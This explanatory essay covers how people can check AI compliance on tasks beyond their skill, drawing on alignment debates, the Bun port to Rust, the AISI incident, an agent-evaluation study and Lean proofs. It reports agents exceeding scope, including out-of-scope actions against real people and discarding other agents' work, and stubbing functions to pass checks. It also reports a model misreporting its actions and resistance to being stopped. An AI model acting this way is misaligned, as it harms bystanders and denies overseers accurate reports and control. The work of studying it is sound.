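# Judging whether an AI did what was asked when the task is beyond human skill

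## Understanding a request, trying to meet it and being able to

Users ask AI systems to do work by describing what they want in ordinary language, and the system responds with a text, a program, an analysis or a series of actions on a computer. The request consists of that description, including any stated limits, and whatever any competent reader would take as implied, such as that a summary should be shorter than the original. A response complies when it meets the request. Users can usually tell whether it does if they could have done the work themselves. It is harder to tell when the user, or perhaps anyone, could not have done the work.

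An AI system can fail to do what was asked because it misunderstands the request, doesn't try to meet it, or isn't able to. Suppose a shop owner who cannot program asks a system to remove the duplicate entries from a list of 4,000 customers and leave everything else alone. The system might be capable and try to comply, but take "duplicate" to mean the same surname at the same address, and so delete one spouse from each couple who share a surname. It might understand the request and be able to meet it, but clean only the first few hundred rows and report the whole list as finished. Or it might understand the request and work honestly through every row, but be unable to recognise that two different spellings belong to one customer.

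In each case she gets a wrong list, and the list alone may not show her why. She wants to know the cause because the remedies differ. Clearer wording fixes a misreading, but it doesn't help if the system understood the work and skipped it. If the system lacks the skill, she needs to give it a smaller job or replace it.

### Christiano's definition

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later settled on the name intent alignment. The definition concerns only the AI's motives. His model of an aligned AI is a human assistant who tries as hard as they can to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that H would mind it, and still count as aligned. Learning more about H would make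 them a better assistant without making them more aligned.

In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to the shop to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. If "trying to do what H wants" is read *de re*, the assistant must aim at the particular thing H wants, oranges, and it fails. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, which only requires the assistant to aim at doing what H wants, whatever that turns out to be, so the assistant is aligned even though it chose apples. An aligned assistant would still consider asking H, weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be, and it could get that judgement wrong too.

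In the case of the shop owner's list, this definition treats both the misread "duplicate" and the unrecognised spellings as shortfalls of knowledge or ability. Only the skipped rows would count against the system's alignment. Someone judging compliance also needs to separate misunderstanding a request from being unable to carry it out, because a person who wanted oranges and got apples did not get what they wanted, even if the assistant meant well.

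Christiano added that it may not be meaningful to ask whether a very weak assistant is aligned with H, for example if it cannot recognise H or communicate with H. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the essay that probably every deep learning system of the time was too weak for talk of its motivation to be coherent. Today's assistants converse with their users, so Christiano's examples of weakness do not describe them, though holding a conversation does not prove that a system has motives.

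Christiano also called his definition extremely imprecise, partly because nobody has settled how words like "intention" apply to an AI system. He thought it a mistake to infer a system's motive from what its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but he argued that it would be wrong to describe a person as having an incentive to maximise it. Training a system to follow requests therefore does not show that the system is trying to follow them.

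### Two ways of dividing the problem

In the comments under the essay, Shah recast the definition as a way of splitting the work into building a system that is trying to do what people want and making it competent enough to succeed. He contrasted this with an older split, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want and then work out how to obtain it by optimisation.

Shah preferred to split the problem into motivation and competence mainly because the urgent danger then falls under motivation. A system that tries to help will make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He could also easily picture a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for his goals, let alone carry it out. Another reason was that if a written goal is slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser can push the result far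 from what anyone wanted (a pattern known as Goodhart's law), whereas a slightly flawed wish to help might do little damage. The split also allows for the system and the person to talk to each other, which is awkward to include in a scheme that sets the goal in advance. Shah granted that the idea was informal and that few people had worked on it.

In the thread, Wei Dai doubted that motivation and competence can be cleanly separated. He gave the example of a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H. Its motives are right, but he saw no obvious way to make it more competent, whereas researchers could give the same properly specified goal to stronger and stronger optimisers. If the imitation were connected to a superintelligent question-answering machine, it might carelessly ask a question that set the machine working towards something disastrous. Shah first answered that this was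 plainly a failure of competence. When Dai asked about the combined system, Shah said that the split between motivation and competence was the wrong tool for analysing it but that, if forced, he would call it a failure of motivation. Dai also objected to the suggestion that problems of competence can wait, and Christiano conceded that he should not have used a definition to imply priorities.

Vanessa Kosoy, who favours a mathematical approach, made the fullest case for definition and optimisation. She held that intent alignment is too ill-defined, and that where its meaning is clear, it is too weak to deal with the urgent core of the problem. For example, a system that infers a person's goals from their behaviour may, if its assumptions about human behaviour are bad, infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue that. It is unclear whether such a system is still trying to do what the person wants,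 and Kosoy asked where being wrong about a user's wishes ends and optimising something unrelated begins. She proposes instead to write down a learning procedure and a set of assumptions about the world, and then prove that under those assumptions the system's performance falls only a limited distance short of a standard.

Shah would not have called her example aligned, though he admitted that the term's boundaries were unclear. He disagreed more deeply about proof. He expected that in a messy world researchers would either prove nothing or prove things from unrealistic assumptions, so he preferred a rougher method that was likely to be ready in time. He compared the choice to building a machine to report whether heads or tails came up more often in 21 coin flips. A machine that is easy to build but misreads each flip 1% of the time is a better plan than a flawless one with only a 50% chance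 of being ready.

Shah's position seems reasonable as a plan for research, but it is less help to a person with a response in front of them. He thought that most cases would be fairly clear to someone with all the information about the situation, but the shop owner has only a list and a message that the job is done. Kosoy's observation that alignment depends on how someone interprets the algorithm applies fully to the shop owner, since she cannot inspect the algorithm. She has some chance of judging compliance, meaning whether the things the system produced and did meet her request.

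### Demonstrations and ratings

Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text. This gives the model much of its knowledge but no dependable habit of doing what people ask. The model gets much of that habit from demonstrations and ratings. In a demonstration, someone writes a request and a good response to it, and the developer trains the model to respond in the same way.

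Developers use ratings to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) (Christiano et al., 2017; Ouyang et al., 2022; both cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). People compare several of a model's responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the first towards responses that the second scores highly. Ratings can be used for more tasks than demonstrations, because people can judge some work they couldn't produce themselves. For example, many people can recognise a good translation into their own language without being able to write one.

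Both methods seem to fail when no person can do the task. People cannot write out a proof they cannot find. The failure is harder to notice with ratings, because a rater who cannot see an error cannot mark it down, and a response that only looks right gets the same rating as one that is right. If responses that only look right are easier to produce, training may teach the model to produce those instead.

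People who have never programmed already ask AI systems for whole applications and get back code they can run but can't read. Professional programmers can read it, but they also struggle with large programs, and some researchers doubt that people could tell whether a million lines of complicated code do what the user intended.

Developers can hope that a model that learns to comply from simple demonstrations will also comply in work that nobody can demonstrate. Researchers at Anthropic reported results in 2026 that partly support this hope. They put models through a stage of training based on different written specifications of values, then trained them all on identical examples of preferences about cheese. On subjects that the examples had not covered, such as art and transport, each model leaned towards the values in its own specification. The earlier stage also allowed training on short,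 simple conversations to improve behaviour in complex tasks where the model acts for itself. Simple examples can therefore affect behaviour well beyond the cases they cover, but in the cheese experiment the differences between models came from the earlier stage, since the examples were the same for all of them. Other researchers study this question with weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels.

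### Following instructions or holding values

The importance of judging compliance depends partly on what developers are trying to build. They could aim for AI that holds human values and acts on them, or AI that does what particular people tell it to do. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd argues for building the first artificial general intelligence to follow instructions. By artificial general intelligence, he means a system that pursues goals, reflects on itself and directs its own continuing learning.

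In his view, nobody is close to knowing what such a system should do far into the future, or how to specify it precisely enough. A system that follows instructions lets people put off that problem and work things out as they go. It should stop when told to. It can also help its developers correct it. They can order it to tell the truth and to check before doing anything consequential, ask it how it would interpret various commands, and repeat all of this as it becomes more capable.

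Herd compares the system to a good employee who, asked to raise sales of one product, does not do it by taking sales from another. Even when quite sure that the boss deep down wants a holiday, the employee does not clear the boss's calendar without asking. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check", and it requires the system to understand people very well. He put current models' grasp of what people mean at over 90%. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further and claims that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they could not do ten years earlier. This is real progress on the old King Midas fear that a machine will grant a wish literally and ruin the person who made it. But at Herd's figure a system could still misread nearly one request in ten, and a system that understands a request perfectly may still not act on it.

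Herd's plan requires progress from roughly human ability to well beyond it to take months or years, so that people have time to ask the system questions and re-engineer it when they dislike the answers. The system must also be trying, at least somewhat, to do as it is told. Herd claimed that building such a system would be a better idea than trying to instil values, though he did not claim it would be wise, and that developers would probably try it.

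The plan also depends on people noticing the system's mistakes, because its safety comes from their corrections. This condition matters more as the work gets harder. Ordering a system to tell the truth does little for a developer who cannot recognise a false answer. A system that is good only in that it follows instructions needs someone who can tell whether it followed them, whereas one that really held good values might behave well unsupervised, though someone would first have to establish that it held them.

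A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) had become less confident that instruction-following would be easy to achieve and more confident that developers would try it. One reason was that developers train models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems all at once, so another aim might override instruction-following at a critical moment. Another was that a system focused on completing its latest instruction has a motive to resist being stopped or given a new one. Herd suggests a ranked list of standing orders with shutdown at the top, though he admits that this feels like a clumsy hack. He also worried about users who trick a model into obeying them without authority, and about what people might order once many of them control such systems. A commenter on the post argued that instructions cannot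 settle conflicts between the people giving them, so a system would have to weigh the effects on others, which would require human values.

Despite this, Herd still thought instruction-following was probably easier than full value alignment, and a June 2026 copy of his profile repeats the view. In the 2025 post he wrote that current models rarely fail to obey, but that even one failure in a thousand would intuitively be far too many for safety unless the surrounding system could catch and absorb them. To measure the failure rate, someone has to recognise the failures, including those in work they could not have done themselves. The shop owner could not have written a program to match her customers' names, but she can open the cleaned list and see that a customer she knows is missing. Her example leaves open whether checking compliance generally takes less skill than doing the task.

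## Taking a request apart and finding the parts anyone can check

Recognising duplicates in the shop owner's list takes some skill at matching names, but anyone can spot a missing customer by comparing the old list with the new one. Many requests have some parts that are easier to check than others, so a person who can't judge a response as a whole may still be able to judge most of its parts.

### Listing the requirements

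A requirement is a part of a request that someone can check separately, such as a length limit, a forbidden action or a standard of quality. The checker lists everything the response must do or avoid, whether stated or implied, and keeps splitting items until a response could fail any one of them and still meet the rest. It is better to do this before reading the response, because a polished answer can change a person's idea of what they asked for. The checker also notes what would show whether each item was met, which might be the output itself, a log of the system's actions, a tool such as a word counter, or somebody with the relevant expertise.

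A large software project from 2026 gives a real list to work on. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, and Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate it into another language, Rust, because Rust's compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) rejects code with many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and the translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of Claude at the peak. He isn't a neutral source, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

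His requirements fall into seven kinds, which cover most requests.

| Kind of requirement | In the Bun port | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which task | Translate the existing program and keep its behaviour and structure | The output, and enough grasp of the request to recognise a different job |
| Form of the output | A Rust file for each of 1,448 Zig files, in code that compiles | The output and a tool |
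| Limits on means | Follow a written translation guide; run no slow commands | A log for the commands; the output and some expertise for the guide |
| Scope of permitted actions | Save only specific files to the shared store of code | A log and a list of what the system may do |
| When to stop or ask | Keep going until the tests pass; leave the final merge to Sumner | A log |
| Standard of quality | Introduce no new bugs; keep the speed; leave code the team can maintain | Tests or measurements for some of it, expertise for the rest |
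| Report of what was done | A true account of which tests ran and passed | The report and a log to compare with it |

Limits on means and limits on scope are easy to mix up. The first restrict how the system does the job, and the second restrict what it may touch while doing it. An agent that translated every file according to the guide and then deleted an unrelated folder would have kept to the permitted means but gone outside its scope.

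An AI can produce a perfect output and still have done something forbidden along the way. Even a skilled reviewer who sees only the finished work can't check whether the AI stayed within scope, or whether it followed most limits on how it could do the task. The reviewer needs a log of the AI's actions, which should come from the computer it worked on because the AI's own report also needs checking.

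### What makes a requirement judgeable

A requirement is judgeable if people who cannot do the task can still tell whether a response meets it, at a stated rate of accuracy and an affordable cost. Checkers make a false acceptance when they pass a requirement the response did not meet, and a false rejection when they fail one it did meet. The false acceptance rate is the share of unmet requirements that checkers pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of met requirements that they fail.

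Anyone who claims that people can judge whether a requirement was met should state who the checkers are, what evidence and how much time they get, and the maximum rates at which they will pass violations and fail compliant actions. For example, a company might claim that office staff with an action log and ten minutes will pass at most 2% of forbidden payments and fail at most 5% of permitted ones.

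A single figure for accuracy can hide a useless check. Suppose that 95 of every 100 responses meet some requirement. A checker who passes everything unread is right 95% of the time, with a false rejection rate of zero and a false acceptance rate of 100%. If m is the share of responses that meet the requirement, a is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate, then

accuracy = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)(1 − a)

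and when m is close to 1, the value of a hardly matters to the result. To measure a and r separately, someone needs a set of responses whose faults they already know. Such a set is hardest to assemble for work that nobody can do.

The chance that every verdict is right falls as a checker judges more requirements, especially ones the checker often gets wrong. Suppose a request has eight requirements, and a checker judges six of them correctly 98% of the time and the other two correctly 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight verdicts are right is 0.98⁶ × 0.60², or about 32%. For the six alone, it is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. The checker does better to give verdicts on those six and mark the other two as unjudged than to give one verdict on the whole request.

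Errors may not be independent, since a checker who misjudges one hard requirement may well misjudge the other. If the two hard verdicts are always right or wrong together, the chance of a fully correct result rises to about 53%. If the two errors occur on different responses as often as possible, it drops to about 18%. Even when each check is 98% accurate and errors are independent, the chance that every verdict is right is only about 50% for a list of 34 requirements.

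A checker does not always need every verdict, though, because one certain breach shows that a response did not comply. Showing that it did comply requires checking the whole list. Some tests of AI systems already score work against the whole list, including Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. A submission has to meet every requirement of a detailed brief, and one with an invented citation scores zero on the main measure.

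### What Sumner could check without reading every line

The finished port added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner knew the old code well and could read the new code, but nobody could have read all of it in the time available. His case is therefore mainly evidence about how much work checking takes. Someone who cannot program could repeat some of his checks but would not understand others.

The form of the code was the easiest part to check. A computer can count the files, and the compiler either accepts the code or lists its errors. At one stage it listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them.

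Sumner checked behaviour with Bun's existing test suite. The team had written it in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite makes about 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. A system can get a perfect score by removing the tests that fail, so Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and he reports that no tests were skipped or deleted in the port. Counting the tests before and after takes no knowledge of Zig or Rust, and neither does timing the program. In five benchmarks, the new version served between 2.8% and 4.8% more web requests per second.

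About two minutes into the full run, agents began overstepping their scope by using commands that set aside or threw away other agents' unsaved work. Sumner banned those commands, along with any other command for the shared store that did not save a specific file. Anyone with the list of banned commands can search a log for them. He used the operating system to cap the tests' memory and processor time, rather than relying on instructions to keep them from overloading the machine. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

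The agents also misread one task. Sumner asked them to get all the sections of the program to compile, and they replaced the functions that would not compile with stubs, which are placeholders that do nothing. Stubs compile, so a checker who relied on the compiler would have accepted the program, although Sumner wanted working functions.

The agents had also begun writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says both problems stopped within a few hours. A non-programmer could apply a rule about comment length, but an agent can obey it by leaving the comment out. Compliance with the rule is therefore weak evidence that the workarounds have gone.

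Sumner had to do more work to check whether the new program behaved like the old one in situations the tests did not cover. He had at least two copies of Claude look for faults in each change. He also read many passages of the two versions side by side, partly to see whether those reviewers were catching the differences. He merged the code once every test passed on all platforms. The team has since found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and failed after it.

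Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line in the old program performed a useful step and checked the result. The equivalent line in Rust is left out of the version that users receive, so the step was lost there, though it still worked in the version that developers use for debugging. A person comparing the two programs could easily miss this fault because the lines match. In another case, an agent had left in a temporary value that cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit. A comment beside the value marked it as a stand-in.

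If passing the test suite counts as a verdict that the port introduced no new bugs, that verdict was a false acceptance. Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only those that somebody has found. Claims that something is absent, such as "no new bugs", are among the hardest to judge without the skill. Formal proof can settle whether work meets some standards of quality, but Sumner had only tests, reviewers and his own reading.

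A simple tool can sometimes measure how much work remains for the expert. Rust lets programmers mark passages of code as "unsafe", which means the compiler no longer guarantees that they handle memory correctly. Anyone can search for the word, but it takes a programmer to judge whether each use is justified. Sumner counted about 13,000 uses, covering about 4% of the code.

Outsiders can check some reports too. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had been using the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran two short commands on his own computer and found that his copy of Claude Code contained Bun 1.4.0, when the latest public release was 1.3.14. He did not have to read the program, though his check assumes that 1.4.0 is the Rust version.

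### Verdicts that turned on scope

In two prominent cases from 2026, evaluators found that an AI system was skilled enough for demanding work and had gone beyond what they allowed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge in July and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went outside the scope of the test in 10 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These proportions are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers'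 filters against cyber misuse. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Someone who can't solve the challenge can still see that strangers were not part of it. Finding the actions took more work. They began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. Staff then went through the runs with automated scans and expert reading. A requirement can take a lot of work to check even if it is easy to judge once someone has the relevant part of the log.

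The limit was also implied. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed and went out of scope anyway. It seems fair to hold the agents to the limit, since any competent person would have assumed it. But reasonable people will disagree about less obvious limits, and a checker can judge them with more confidence if the request states them.

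AISI (2026) returned to the incident on 23 October to investigate why it had happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation for that investigation, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

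The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the researchers edited the model's notes to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, and that this did not slow it down. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 took the out-of-scope step 83% of the time, against 0–13% for three other models. A checker could therefore be badly wrong to assume that a model will stay in scope because it answers sensibly when asked whether an action would be acceptable.

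The other case concerns a product, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation, and how it communicates back to the user" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

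According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within scope. An agent that pushes through obstacles finishes more jobs, but some of those obstacles are limits the user intended. A developer who judges only whether the job got done may therefore select for agents that ignore limits. Neither article gives a rate for the failures, so outsiders have OpenAI's verdict but not the evidence behind it.

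OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training for its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI says the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. IBTimes UK lists launch results for the quality and cost of the model's work, but none for how often it stays within scope.

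### When the checkers disagree

The AISI agents went so far out of scope that few people would dispute the verdict. Ordinary breaches can be harder to judge, even in work that takes no rare skill. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied customer service using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated airline or retail customer, reads and changes a database, and must follow a written company policy.

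Im ran 2,160 conversations. Two people, Im and a colleague from the same company, judged 120 of them using the policy, the full conversation and a record of every change to the database. For each conversation, they decided whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone.

The judges agreed on policy compliance only 65% of the time. They then met and settled on a narrower criterion: an agent complied if the final state complied, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes during the conversation. Each judge reviewed all 120 again, and agreement rose to 74%.

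Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and it stayed at about 0.31. Both people had become readier to answer "compliant", which on these figures raised chance agreement from about 49% to about 63%. Im had also chosen another measure in advance, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can come out low when one answer dominates. That measure rose from about 0.32 to 0.60, so the size of the improvement depends on the correction.

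Agreement between checkers also gives a rough idea of their accuracy. If two checkers are each right with probability p and make independent errors, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At 65% agreement p is about 77%, and at 74% it is about 85%. If the checkers share some misreadings, their true accuracy is lower. These people could have done the agent's job themselves, and their accuracy was probably well below the 98% in the earlier example.

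Automatic evaluators did no better. Im compared four of them with the human labels, which the two people had finalised by discussing their disagreements. The figures are weighted so that the 120 conversations represent all 2,160. On policy compliance, the four evaluators matched the labels between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time. A rule that answers "compliant" to everything matched them 68.8% of the time, though it is useless in practice because its false acceptance rate is 100%. None of the evaluators beat the rule, but the margins of error overlap, so they may not be worse than it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model Im tried as a judge, scored 59.9%, and 46.0% when it also had the policy document.

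Im attributes the difficulty to checkers having to interpret the policy, work out what the agent should have done, and assess the results of what it did. The two people also had not agreed at the start whether a corrected mistake is still a breach. And because a single verdict on a whole policy covers many requirements, small errors on each can add up, as they did in the example of eight requirements.

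Narrowing the criterion made agreement easier but dropped some of the limits on how the AI could do the task. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8–17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

A simple check of the log did much better than the AI judges on one narrow requirement, that the agent not change the database when the policy required a refusal. Human labelers identified 11 forbidden changes and 55 conversations in which the agent did everything right.

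| Checker | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini reading the full conversation | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol reading the full conversation | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy as well | 0 | 40 |
| Comparison with the benchmark's answer key | 0 | 9 |
| Simple log check | 0 | 2 |

The log check uses no AI model. It compares whether the task called for a change with whether the log records one, and raises an alarm if they differ. The models read a polite conversation that ended smoothly, and mostly passed it. When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the good work as failing.

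The log check's perfect score follows partly from how Im defined a forbidden change. Im counted one only where an unexpected change had occurred and human labelers had marked the decision wrong, and the check looks for exactly such unexpected changes. Its two false rejections are more informative, though the sample is small. Someone also has to decide beforehand whether each task calls for a change. The benchmark supplies these decisions, but a business would have to make its own. The check also doesn't test whether a change was the right one. Human labelers marked 53 decisions about changing the database as wrong, and the check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent was supposed to make a change and did, but got the content or the timing wrong.

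Im recommends breaking policy compliance down further by turning each clause into a test on individual events in the log and setting apart the clauses that are open to interpretation. A clause such as "no refunds after 30 days" is easy to test because the log holds the relevant dates, but two people with the same log could still disagree about a clause that allows refunds "in exceptional circumstances". Im has not built these tests and describes building them as the study's main open problem.

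## Checking the question when a machine checks the answer

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026, a swarm of AI agents at Anthropic spent 11 days turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of machine-checkable code. Nobody is going to read all that code, but the theorem fits in one sentence: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Someone who asked for a proof only has to confirm that the code proves that sentence.

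A program called a proof assistant makes this possible. It reads statements and proofs in a formal language and checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, which its community reviews.

### From the request to the verdict

Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of different prime numbers no more than two apart, such as 11 and 13. A person or an AI first translates this request into a formal statement. The AI then writes a proof of the statement in Lean, and Lean checks whether the proof is valid. Nobody has to read the proof, but a person then reads the formal statement, along with the definitions it relies on, and decides whether it matches the request.

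If Lean works correctly, its acceptance of a proof guarantees that the statement, exactly as written, follows from the axioms in use. An author can get around this by leaving a gap in the proof with the keyword "sorry" or by adding an axiom that assumes the very thing in question. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, count a proof as a success only if it uses neither loophole. A tool can look for both, so this part of the check requires no mathematics. But Lean cannot check whether the statement is the one the user wanted.

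Checking only the question still saves a lot of reading. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page document. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that each result came with a formal proof that a machine can re-check. A reader who only wants to know whether the results are true can read the formal statements and their definitions instead of the whole document.

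The remaining check is short, but people can get it wrong. Here is an invented translation of the request about primes:

```
theorem close_primes (N : ℕ) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ p ≤ q ∧ q ≤ p + 2
```

In words, for every whole number N there are primes p and q such that p is greater than N, q is at least as large as p, and q is at most two more than p. The user asked for a proof of a form of the twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians have tried and failed to prove for generations. But the translator dropped the word "different", so the formal version takes only a few lines to prove, because the AI can use any prime above N as both p and q. Lean would be right to accept the proof, but the user would not have what they asked for. Changing "p ≤ q" to "p < q" fixes the statement.

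A person could find this mistake without being able to prove anything, by trying a pair that shouldn't count, such as 13 and 13.

Dropping a condition can also make a statement false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem about functions reaching a maximum on a set. If the translator forgets to say that the set isn't empty, the theorem fails, since a function on an empty set has no maximum. This kind of mistake tends to be noticed because nobody can prove the statement. If a mistake makes the statement easier to prove, the resulting proof looks like a success. Some tests reward both kinds of mistake. Epoch AI has a benchmark of open problems in which a model must prove a conjecture or its negation, so a model could score by disproving a statement that someone had accidentally made false.

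### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős's questions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, responded in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) opened. Before anyone got excited, he wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right.

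Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in at least one source. But Erdős had asked it in two versions, and the AI had solved the easier one, which Bloom put at the level of a mathematics competition. The harder version came from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the proof did not appear to address it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, but nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

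The Lean translation was accurate, but an accurate translation also carries over any mistakes in the request. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder problem and miswritten it in two collections in 1997. Anyone who compared the Lean statement with those collections would have approved it, and it took someone who knew the problem's history to see that the asker may have wanted more. Aristotle seems to have done what was asked, because the missing condition was not so obvious that any competent reader would have supplied it.

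As a precaution, a person can write the formal statement and leave only the proof to the AI. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on problem 124, did this for problem 367, writing the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. This stops the AI from choosing an easier question, but people make mistakes in formal statements too.

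### How often the translation is wrong

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, measured how often experts make mistakes when formalising theorem statements. Over ten months they wrote Lean statements, without proofs, for the main results of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal. They checked each statement in depth for missing hypotheses and mishandled special cases, then had AI models audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

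An error rate of 22% after careful review by specialists is high, and the true rate could be higher if the audits missed errors, though nobody has reported another since the release. A larger public collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 statements by October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes to statements that did not match their intended meaning, or about one fix for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several.

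Statements written by AI vary widely in how faithful they are to the original. Human reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* (2026) judged 47 of 59 faithful. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a hand check of seven translations that had counted as successes, three of which were unfaithful. One left a gap in its central definition, and another stated only half of an equivalence. The human auditors in *M2F* (2026) compared textbook theorems with their Lean versions and found nothing to correct. Textbook material is probably easier to translate because its definitions are standard. AI audits help, but they aren't a substitute for reading the statements. The audit in *Fyan* (2026) covered 300 statements and missed 46 mismatches.

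Translation errors may also be most common in incorrect steps, where they do the most harm. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip that Lean would not accept, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. The tool kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it. This corrected the student's error, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning, so a teacher who relied on the translation would not have seen the slip.

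*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. In one example, an invalid reasoning step involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5. The translation model changed x to a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the invalid step became provable.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest trial of this way of checking began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain faults, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results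 have a Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third.

Outsiders can rerun the machine check for those results and then read the statement, but the other results need specialists to go through the proof itself. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

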